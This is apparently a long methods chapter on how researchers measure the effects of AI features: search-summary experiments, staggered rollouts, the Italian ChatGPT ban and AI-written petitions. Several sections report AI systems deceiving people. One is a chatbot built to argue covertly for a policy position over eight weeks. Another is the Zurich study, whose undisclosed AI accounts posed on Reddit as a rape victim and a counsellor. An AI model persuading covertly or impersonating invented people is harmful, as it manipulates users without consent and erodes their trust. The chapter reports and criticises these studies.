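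Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 remained after exclusions, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. 1,574 were ineligible, 447 did not finish the survey or install the extension, and 581 failed the browsing check. Agarwal and Sen removed another 43 people because of problems with their data, including 19 who rated search results for Google.

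The researchers had planned for about 1,500 people, according to their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). The shortfall mattered little because they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points in clicks. The formula given earlier would require about 1,570 per group because it assumes one answer per person, whereas each person in this study contributed dozens of searches, with clicks recorded immediately after each one.

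The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid AI Overviews from 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search. When it hid an AI Overview, it moved the remaining results up to close the gap, so the page looked like an ordinary results page. A blank space would have made people suspicious and might have changed where they clicked. Pages loaded about equally fast in both groups.

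The extension recorded when Google would have shown a summary, even if it then hid it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare only the searches that the experiment affected, which usually requires the company's own records. The April 2026 draft covers 70,132 searches over two weeks, about 42% of which triggered an AI Overview:

| Outcome | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
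| Clicks to other websites per search, when Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks to other websites per search, when it produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click, when Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Searches with no such click, when it produced none | 50% | 47% |

When an AI Overview appeared, it reduced clicks by (0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 = 38%. With the group that saw the summary as the baseline, hiding it raised clicks by about 60%, so headlines about lost traffic are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

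The second row is a placebo test. When Google produced no summary, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike. The difference was small and not statistically significant. A large difference would have suggested that the groups differed in some other way, or that the extension itself changed how people searched.

A revision in June gave nearly the same results. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click, compared with 38% and 33% in April. It also found that clicks were of similar quality in both groups, judged by how long people stayed on a site and how often they left quickly, whereas Google had claimed that clicks after an AI Overview are of higher quality. According to Agarwal and Sen's summary of the work, links inside the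 AI Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

Hiding the summaries at random also made it possible to measure the confounding in simpler comparisons, such as Pew's comparison of searches with and without a summary. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with a summary had 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one, close to the experiment's estimate of about 0.24. But this simple comparison would have overstated the rise in searches without a click (22 points instead of 18).

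A website owner may care more about the overall effect than about the 38%. Across all searches, including those that triggered no summary, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, or about 19%. This is the effect of making summaries available, and it will grow if Google shows them for more searches, even if the effect of each summary stays the same.

### What participants noticed

In the final survey, over 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their search page or were not sure. Agarwal and Sen read the unsure participants' comments and found no sign that anyone had guessed what the extension did. A feature that appeared on about two fifths of searches had disappeared for two weeks, and hardly anyone reported noticing. This is another reason to doubt surveys that ask people how often they see AI summaries.

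Satisfaction didn't change either. People in both groups rated their search experience, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from websites without a measurable improvement for users. But these ratings are of search in general and don't show whether people found correct answers, since someone can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer in a summary as with a correct one.

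People sent to AI Mode were much less satisfied, with ratings more than a point lower, and many uninstalled the extension or used another one to get around it. Their leaving made the groups hard to compare. If the people who disliked AI Mode most left first, the ratings of those who stayed understate how unpopular it was. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google, but part of that gap may be because people who like visiting websites left soonest. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

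### The Washington Post's search page

The Washington Post ran an experiment on its website before launching an AI search feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers who first searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles. None of the readers had to sign up or install anything.

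Readers with AI answers read 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read about 6% more articles in total. Counting only articles per search would have made it look as if the AI answers reduced reading.

Agarwal and Sen also tested whether hiding AI Overviews changed how often people searched. People whose AI Overviews were hidden made an average of 5 fewer searches than the ordinary group's 98. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

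In the newspaper experiment, Lee and colleagues report that AI answers increased readers' consumption of widely read topics by 69%, which would give readers more in common. However, they counted an AI answer as consumed if the page displayed it. The share of readers who opened an article on such a topic was 36.9% in the control group and 35.1% in the AI group. Whether AI answers gave people more shared knowledge depends on how many people read them, which the records do not show.

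Another problem with the random assignment was that the share of new readers who received AI answers varied from day to day, and the newspaper did not disclose its assignment code or intended split. A varying share can create a false effect. Suppose 1,000 readers arrive on a quiet day and search twice each, and another 1,000 arrive on a day with big news and search four times each. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second get AI answers, readers with AI average 2.4 searches and readers without it average 3.2. AI would seem to reduce searching by a quarter even if it had no effect.

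Lee and colleagues dealt with this in their significance tests by comparing readers who arrived on the same day. The two groups also differed slightly before their first search. For example, 64% of the control group and 60% of the AI group had entered through the home page. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

Removing automated traffic may have introduced another difference between the groups. The researchers excluded visitors who searched like bots, for instance at nearly fixed intervals. This removed 23% of the control group but 17% of the AI group. The gap may have arisen because more bots came on days when few visitors received AI answers. AI answers may also have changed how people searched, and so who looked like a bot, in which case the filter removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

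### AI behind an online shop

Shoppers are even less likely to notice AI that only improves a search result or a product description. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The samples ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of shoppers or products. In some experiments, AI interpreted searches in different languages, wrote product descriptions or translated live chats with customer service.

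The effects on sales ranged from none detectable in advertising to a 16.3% increase from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. AI search and product descriptions raised sales by about 2 to 3%. Sales rose mainly because more people bought something, rather than because people spent more per purchase. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse, so there is no sign that AI led shoppers to make purchases they regretted.

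The alternative to AI differed between the experiments. Shoppers without the chatbot had no live help before buying, so a human assistant might have produced the same 16.3% gain or a larger one. In most of the other experiments, people did the work in the control group. Managers had picked the uses that looked most promising, so the results don't show what AI would do in an average part of the business.

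One of the seven experiments randomised products instead of shoppers, which can make AI look better than it is. Suppose 100 shoppers choose between two similar lamps, and each lamp would normally sell 50. If an AI-written description moves five buyers from one lamp to the other, the lamps sell 55 and 45. The lamp with the AI description sells 22% more than the other, but the shop sells no more lamps than before. The same can happen between companies if a platform gains sales that its competitors lose.

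### Eight weeks of covert persuasion and one open conversation

In the basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues acted as the company, building a chatbot and recruiting people to use it. One group used the covertly persuasive version for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary version and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved support for the $1,500 payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, compared with 1 point for the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

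Most earlier experiments on AI persuasion resembled the open conversation, in that researchers paid people to discuss a chosen political topic. In ordinary use the topic seldom comes up, and after five weeks only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had heard it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to every group's chatbot home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

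Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who heard the argument because of their assignment, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments had a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the topic heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views did not change more.

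Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it but might have heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. When the chatbot praised social media in an earlier test, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still three times the effect on people who had heard the covert argument. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

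Compared with the control group, participants given the persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). A company that used stronger persuasion might sway more people, but it would also risk losing more users.

### What these experiments say about a population

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't make the participants resemble the population. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so people who rarely use chatbots would probably have encountered even less persuasion outside the study.

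Who volunteers matters most if the effect varies between people. In the April draft by Agarwal and Sen, hiding an AI Overview raised clicks by 0.32 per search among people over 37 and by 0.18 among younger people. Most American adults are over 37, but only about half of the sample was, so the effect in the whole population could be larger than the published average if older volunteers search like other older people. The sample also excludes searches on phones.

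Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, so many participants had been seeing them for more than a year. Hiding the summaries for two weeks shows the effect of removing them briefly, but not how people would search if the summaries had never existed. An effect that builds up slowly, such as losing the habit of checking sources, would hardly appear in that time.

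Perhaps the largest gap is that everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. Hiding summaries from 374 people did not noticeably change any publisher's income. If everyone clicks less, some websites may lay off writers or close, and then search results will change for all users, whether or not they see summaries. Studies of a feature's nationwide launch, such as one that measured Wikipedia traffic, can detect some of these changes.

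Holdout groups also miss effects that spread from person to person. Suppose using an AI feature shifts a person's opinion by 1 point, and having most of their friends use it adds another 2 points, whether or not they use the feature themselves. An early test that gives the feature to 1% of people finds a difference of about 1 point, because hardly anyone's friends have it yet. After the launch, a 1% holdout also finds about 1 point, because people in both groups now have friends who use it. The launch changed users' opinions by 3 points, but neither experiment can detect the other 2, however large or long it is. To measure them, researchers would have to randomise whole groups of connected people.

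### The undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Hidden exposure is hard to study if participants have to know about it, and researchers at the University of Zurich concluded that they could not ask users of r/changemyview for consent. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there without users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators told members what had happened, in an announcement that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) preserves.

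Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. To personalise the arguments, the researchers used another language model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The university's ethics committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

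The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI, and that they would have refused if the researchers had asked. They added that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's members. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they cannot trust that the others are human.

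The researchers replied that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important.

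Reddit threatened legal action over the experiment, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The researchers then apologised, said that they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The results may also have been unreliable. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts, so some of the users the AI appeared to persuade may have been bots.

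There is a serious argument for some experiments without consent. In an op-ed described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), Christopher Chabris and a co-author argue that testing two versions on people can be more ethical than imposing one untested version on everyone. People often object to the experiment but accept the untested version, even though its effects are just as uncertain.

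This argument applies well to a holdout group. If Google is going to show AI Overviews to everyone anyway, withholding them from 1% of users exposes nobody to more AI, and it may reveal a harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. The argument doesn't apply to the Zurich experiment, because nobody on the forum would have read comments from a rape victim the researchers had invented if the experiment hadn't been run. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025) condemns the Zurich experiment but defends experiments on technology that respect the people in them.

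### Consent to an unspecified change

Researchers can ask people to agree to a change without saying exactly what it will be. They might write in the consent form that a browser extension will record browsing and may alter some pages for two weeks. Afterwards, they debrief participants by explaining what they changed and why. *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface* cites a proposal to make debriefing standard in field experiments, partly because it holds researchers accountable to the people they studied.

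An extension can also keep the experiment away from people who never agreed to it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, describe one that replaces posts and comments on Reddit with the researchers' own text, but only on the participant's screen. The extension records the participant's votes and replies without sending them to Reddit. Researchers could use this to compare AI-written and human-written arguments without posting either on the forum. But nobody can answer the participant's replies, so the method cannot show how a real debate would continue.

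Warning people may make them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Every group received this warning, so it does not bias the comparison between them, but people without a warning might have been easier to persuade. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of covert persuasion on people who know that persuasion is possible.

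Researchers can test how much a warning matters by randomising it. Mao and colleagues showed 219 people either real or altered Reddit posts and warned some of them that the posts might have been altered. Neither the alteration nor the warning significantly changed how unusual the posts seemed. But the test used only two posts and could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. The owner of one real post had also deleted its title and text, so that post may have looked odd too. And a warning that doesn't help people spot altered posts may still make them harder to persuade.

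Asking for consent also changes who takes part. As with metered panels, people who worry about privacy may be more likely to refuse, and may react differently to AI.

Debriefing interferes with measuring long-term effects. Once people learn that a chatbot was trying to change their minds, their later answers reflect that knowledge as well as the persuasion. Researchers testing whether an effect lasts six months must either leave people uninformed for six months or debrief them earlier and lose the measurement. The longer researchers wait, the more chances participants have to act on what they heard, for example by voting.

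## Using staggered rollouts as experiments

Companies often release an AI feature in some countries months before others. During the delay, researchers can compare people who have the feature with people who don't, without recruiting volunteers or misleading anyone. A rollout to a whole country can also reveal spillover that small experiments miss. But companies don't choose the countries at random, so other differences between the countries can confound the comparison.

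### Comparing changes over time

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. Suppose a search engine adds AI summaries in one country in May, and researchers measure the share of searches that lead to a click on a website:

| | Before May | After May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with summaries | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
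| Country without summaries | 54% | 51% | −3 points |

Someone who looked only at the period after May would conclude that summaries lower clicks by 1 point. Someone who looked only at the first country would conclude that they lower clicks by 10 points. The first comparison ignores the gap that existed before May, and the second ignores the fall that happened even without summaries. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

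effect = (50 − 60) − (51 − 54) = −7 points

This assumes that clicks in the first country would have fallen from 60% to 57% without summaries. The result is the effect of making summaries available. Lasting differences between the countries, such as income or age, cancel out even if nobody has measured them.

### Parallel trends and how they fail

The calculation is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers cannot test this directly, because nobody can observe how the first country would have changed after May without summaries. Instead, they can compare the two groups' changes month by month before the launch, or run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation on pre-launch data with a false, earlier launch date.

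Passing these checks makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. Noisy data can hide a difference in trends. Outcomes in two countries can also follow the same trend for years and then diverge in the month of the launch for another reason, such as an election or a change in how a search engine ranks websites. A company may pick its first countries because use of its product is already growing fastest there. If people in the unexposed country find a way to use the feature, the estimate will usually be too small.

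When a rollout has several launch dates, researchers can also miss an effect by comparing late countries with early ones. Suppose an AI feature raises an outcome by 2 points in its first six months and by 4 points after that. Country A gets it in January and country B in July. After July, the outcome rises by 2 points in B, but it also rises by 2 in A (from 2 to 4), so researchers who use A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the feature did nothing in B. Some standard regressions make this comparison automatically. Researchers can avoid it by comparing each country only with countries that do not have the feature yet.

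### Visits to Wikipedia in three languages

Google began showing AI Overviews to all American users on 15 May 2024, but did not start releasing them in the European Union until March 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to estimate how the summaries affect visits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's public data do not show which country a reader is in, so the study used the English edition to represent readers who could see AI Overviews and the German and French editions to represent readers who could not.

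The October 2026 version of the study compares the same articles in two languages, with 499,927 articles in the German comparison and 530,873 in the French one. If a volcano erupts, readers look it up in both languages, so the comparison largely removes the effect of news. The outcome is monthly visits from search engines. The data cover December 2023 to December 2024, and the study treats May as the first month with AI Overviews.

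Search visits to English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German articles and by 4.82% relative to French ones. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 3% to 8% and 2% to 7%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that this is about 100 million fewer visits a month.

### Why the first draft found 15%

A draft from February 2026 put the fall at about 15%. It used total page views instead of search visits, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. But its result depended mostly on a choice that has nothing to do with the data: whether to compare numbers of views or percentages. The draft's figures for average daily views per article show why (the second row combines the four languages):

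| | Before | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

The draft's main model assumed that, without AI Overviews, an English article would have lost as many daily views as an article in another language, about 21. It therefore attributed the other 221 lost views, 15% of 1,458, to AI Overviews. But losing 21 views is a drop of about 14% for an article with 153 daily views and only about 1% for an article with 1,458.

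If we instead assume that English views would have fallen by the same percentage as the others, they would have dropped to about 1,261 without AI Overviews. The actual figure of 1,216 is only 3.5% lower. The February draft reported this 3.5% as a robustness check and the 15% in its abstract.

Percentages are the more plausible choice here. If people everywhere started using Wikipedia a tenth less, popular articles would lose far more visits than obscure ones. The October version therefore uses a percentage model, called Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, for its main results:

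expected visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × exposure)

The article effect gives each article its own usual level of visits in each language. The month effect raises or lowers visits to all articles by the same percentage. Exposure is 1 for English articles from May onwards and 0 otherwise, so AI Overviews multiply English visits by exp(β). The estimate of β using German articles as the comparison is −0.056, which multiplies English visits by about 0.945.

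Taking the logarithm of each count is a simpler way to study percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm, and an article with 20 visits a month would influence the result as much as one with 20,000.

### Filling in the missing counts

Wikipedia does not publish very small visit counts, so an article that loses most of its readers can disappear from the data. If researchers dropped such articles, they would exclude some of the largest drops in visits and underestimate the effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore selected articles using only data from the five months before May, and kept them regardless of what happened to their traffic later.

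They filled each later gap with the value least favourable to their finding, which was 10 visits for an English article and 0 for a German or French one. Using the opposite values gave falls of about 5.5% and 4.9%, almost the same as before. The missing counts are too small to matter much compared with articles that have thousands of visits.

### How parallel the trends were

Before May, English search visits showed no significant steady drift relative to German or French, but some individual months differed significantly from April. Monthly estimates also suggest that English was gaining on French before the launch. If that gain had continued without AI Overviews, the fall they caused would be about 11% instead of 5%.

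Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested how far the trends could diverge before their result disappeared. The fall remained statistically significant when they let English drift away from German every month after the launch by up to 40% of the largest monthly shift seen before it. For French, the limit was 35%. They consider this robust because such drifts can add up over eight months. But if the largest earlier shift could recur every month, the data would be compatible with no effect.

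A placebo test with a pretend launch in March 2024 found no significant effect. However, the French test had a standard error of about 1.8%, so it could reliably detect only a false effect of about 5% or more, which is as large as the effect the study reports.

The biggest weakness is that all the earlier data come from December to April, so they cannot show whether English traffic normally falls more than German or French traffic in summer. A separate comparison with Japanese suggests that seasonal differences could matter. From May to July 2024, before AI Overviews reached Japan, English search visits fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese.

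The true effect on an English article cannot depend on which language researchers compare it with. The gap between 5% and 16.5% must therefore come from the different months, the different articles or the comparison languages' own trends. School calendars are one possible cause, because American pupils start their summer holidays weeks before Japanese pupils do. Data from the summer of 2023 would help test this.

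Agarwal and Sen object more generally that the Wikipedia design cannot fully rule out other events that affected the languages differently at the same time. Their experiment avoids this problem because it hid AI Overviews at random.

### How a 40% fall in clicks becomes a 5% fall in visits

Agarwal and Sen report that, in that experiment, an AI Overview reduced clicks to websites by 39.8%. The fall of only 5% for Wikipedia is compatible with this because the two figures cover different searches. The 39.8% applies only to searches where Google produced an AI Overview, while the Wikipedia figure covers all search visits to the English edition, from any country and any search engine. Most of those visits came from searches that AI Overviews did not affect.

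We can estimate how much the effect should shrink by multiplying four numbers:

expected fall = US share of visits × Google's share of searches × share of searches with an AI Overview × reduction in clicks

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the American share of English Wikipedia traffic at about 40% and Google's share of the search market at about 90%. The share of searches with an AI Overview depends on the study and the date. It was 18% in Pew's browsing panel in March 2025, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figure. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in early 2026, it was about 42%. The lower and higher figures give:

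0.40 × 0.90 × 0.18 × 0.398 = 2.6%

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.42 × 0.398 = 6.0%

The observed falls of 4.82% and 5.45% lie between these values, so both studies could be right.

The calculation assumes that only Americans saw AI Overviews, which stopped being true during the study. Google released them in six more countries, including India and the United Kingdom, on 15 August 2024, and in more than 100 countries on 28 October. This raises the expected fall:

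| Share of English Wikipedia visits from places with AI Overviews | Expected fall if 18% of searches have one | Expected fall if 42% do |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The October expansion may also have reached some French speakers outside the European Union. If so, French visits fell too, and the comparison understates the effect on English visits.

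Another assumption is that searches leading to Wikipedia are like other searches. Wikipedia searches probably trigger AI Overviews more often, because many are factual questions. The click reduction may also differ for Wikipedia. PPC Land reports that the experiment found a clear effect for searches seeking information, but no significant effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something. The largest losses were at the top of the results, where Wikipedia often appears. But AI Overviews often cite Wikipedia, which could bring back some visitors.

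The two figures for how often AI Overviews appear also don't match the Wikipedia study in date. Both come from after 2024, and the share may have been below 18% when the study began. The 39.8% figure comes from desktop users in 2026, while the Wikipedia data include phones.

These assumptions are so uncertain that the agreement between the studies is only a rough check. The reverse calculation is just as uncertain, because a 5.1% fall in Wikipedia visits implies that each AI Overview reduced clicks by 34% if 42% of searches had one, but by 79% if 18% did. The experiment therefore gives the better estimate of the effect per search, while the rollout study estimates the total loss for one large website.

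### An AI writing tool for petitions

In 2023, the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada got it in October, and Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the unexposed group for the eleven weeks it lacked the tool. Change.org employees confirmed the dates and the delay. The delay arose from internal logistics, so it is unlikely that the company held the tool back because of how Australian petitions were doing.

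Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions. Their main comparison uses about 279,000 of them, all in English and from these four countries. It covers the 11 weeks of unequal access and 65 weeks from before the company started testing the tool. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they could not tell who had the tool then.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval |
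|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) | 47 to 60 words |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.51 points | −6.36 to 1.34 points |

Similarity is a score from −1 to 1 for how alike two petitions are, averaged over all pairs posted in the same country and week.

The evidence that the tool changed the text is strong. Before the tool, fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share rose to 4–5%, first in the three countries that got the tool in October and then in Australia around December. Australia's later change makes a coincidence much less likely. A placebo test with a pretend launch in October 2022, covering the same season one year earlier, found no significant effects. The Wikipedia study's data did not allow such a test.

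### Did the tool make petitions less successful?

The result for comments is much less certain. The interval extends from a drop in the share of petitions with a comment, from 35% to below 29%, to a rise to slightly above 36%. The largest drop would mean that nearly one in five petitions that would otherwise have received a comment did not get one because of the tool. The study therefore does not establish that the tool did harm or that it had no effect, although the words "but not Outcomes" in its title could suggest that it had none. The study does make a large improvement unlikely.

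The interval may also be too narrow. Corpus and colleagues calculated it by treating each month as a separate source of random error. But the tool arrived country by country, and only one country lacked it. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, for example, which could have changed how people there used the site. Collecting more Australian petitions from the same weeks would not remove that effect.

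When Corpus and colleagues treated each country as the source of random error instead, the interval for comments widened to between −8.31 and 3.29 points. The share of petitions with at least ten signatures fell by 5.33 points, which was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in the country-based one (interval −11.61 to 0.95). Corpus and colleagues warn that four countries are too few for country-based intervals to be reliable.

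India and New Zealand also got the tool late and could have served as further comparisons, but their petitions had not followed trends similar to those in the exposed countries. Corpus and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of Australia, India and New Zealand whose earlier history resembles that of an exposed country. This gave similar results.

### From access to use

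All of these estimates are effects of access. A detector built for the study suggests that over half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated. If half of the authors used the tool and it affected only their petitions, the effect on users' petitions is

−2.51 / 0.5 = −5.0 points

with an interval from −12.7 to 2.7.

As in the basic-income experiment, however, the correct divisor is the increase in AI use that access caused. In the last of the eleven weeks, the detector flagged 67.9% of petitions in the countries with the tool and 27.7% in Australia. Some Australians were presumably using ChatGPT, and some of the flags were false alarms. If access raised AI use by this 40-point difference, the effect on the additional AI-written petitions is −2.51 / 0.40, or about −6.2 points, with an interval from about −16 to 3.

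This division is wrong if the tool also affected petitions written without it. Petitions compete for the same readers, who may start ignoring all of them if many sound alike. Part of the 2.51-point loss would then fall on petitions written without AI, but the division would attribute all of it to people who used the tool. Switching from ChatGPT to the built-in tool causes a similar problem, because it may change people's petitions without changing the amount of AI use.

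Access could also change who writes petitions. Corpus and colleagues found no significant change in the number of writers. Among people who wrote one petition before the tool and another after it, the second petitions were 39% longer and received comments less often, which fits the main results. But second petitions tended to do worse in every group, including people who never had the tool.

The division does not work for the other two results in the table. The 49% is a change in the median, and the median of a mixed group is not an average of the medians of users and non-users. Similarity depends on pairs of petitions. If half of all petitions are AI-written, about a quarter of pairs contain two AI-written petitions and half contain one of each kind.

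### What the petitions reveal about their readers

During the eleven weeks, Change.org did not tell readers that AI might have written a petition, though some may have guessed from the style. The study measures how often petitions attracted support when a larger share of them was AI-written and none were labelled, not how reading an AI-written petition affects a person's opinions or willingness to sign.

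Support for a petition also depends on what its writer does. Most petitions reach signers through social media, news coverage and friends. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people who let AI write their petition may feel less attached to it and share it less. In that case, comments could fall even if every reader found the AI text more convincing.

That possibility is realistic because the petitions did seem to improve. Fourteen graduate students, none of them from the communities the petitions addressed, rated 417 petitions. Average persuasiveness on a five-point scale rose from 2.46 for petitions written before the tool was available to 3.12 for those written with access to it. Before the tool, more persuasive petitions were clearly more likely to receive a comment, but this link later weakened.

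The study also groups petitions by the writer's country, but readers can sign petitions from any country. Australian writers lacked the tool, but Australian readers could have seen AI-written American petitions throughout the eleven weeks, so they are not an unexposed group. To estimate the effect on readers, researchers would need Change.org's records of which petitions each visitor opened and signed, and some random variation in which version of a petition each visitor saw.

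## Using bans, outages, launches and model changes

Many changes in AI reach everyone on the same day, and some take AI away. Researchers can often use these too as natural experiments, which are changes in exposure that resemble random assignment but that researchers did not arrange. What they can learn depends on who gained or lost access, for how long, and whether the AI's output changed.

| Sudden change | What happens to exposure | Usual comparison | Effect it can show |
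|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | One country loses access for weeks | Similar countries | Losing the tool for some weeks |
| Outage | Everyone loses access for minutes or hours | The same hours on other days | Losing the tool briefly and without warning |
| Launch | Everyone gains access at once | Activities or people that the tool affects less | Gaining access, over months or years |
| Model update | Access stays the same, but the answers change | Users of another version | Getting one version's answers instead of another's |

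As with rollouts, researchers only need to know when and where AI was available. If a chatbot goes down for an afternoon, an accountant's clients get less AI-assisted advice, even though they never knew they were getting any.

### Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people write and share software. They compared users who gave their location as Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

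They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to change other people's code. During the ban, this count fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 2% to 10%. The groups' trends did not differ significantly in the weeks before the ban.

The interval may be too narrow, as in the petition study, because only one country differed from the rest. The estimated falls also varied from week to week, at 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%. The last of these weeks included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday in 2023. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but that adjustment would not account for people who also took the Monday off. Portugal has a holiday on the same date, but France does not.

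Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban, comparing the four days before it with the four days after. According to Bonabi and colleagues, they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, and an improvement among less experienced programmers. Bonabi and colleagues instead found a 15.2% fall in productivity among the newest quarter of users. They argue that four days is too short to capture software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own estimate was largest in the first week, so the length of the window does not explain the disagreement.

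They also say that access to ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But this figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so it doesn't estimate the effect of access. It may reflect a backlog or something unrelated to ChatGPT. During the ban, knowledge sharing fell by a statistically insignificant 2.8%.

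Some Italians could get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. If half of would-be ChatGPT users did this and were unaffected by the ban, the 6.4% fall would imply a 12.8% fall under complete enforcement. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects using only data from the first week of the ban, when they assume few people had a VPN. But installing a VPN takes minutes, and they had no direct data on who used one.

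Programmers could also have switched to another AI tool. To check this, Bonabi and colleagues separated projects in languages that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, fully supported from projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Switching to Copilot would make the fall smaller in the first group, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the groups really differed. They also say that no other general-purpose chatbot was publicly available at the time. They considered those of Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was already in preview.

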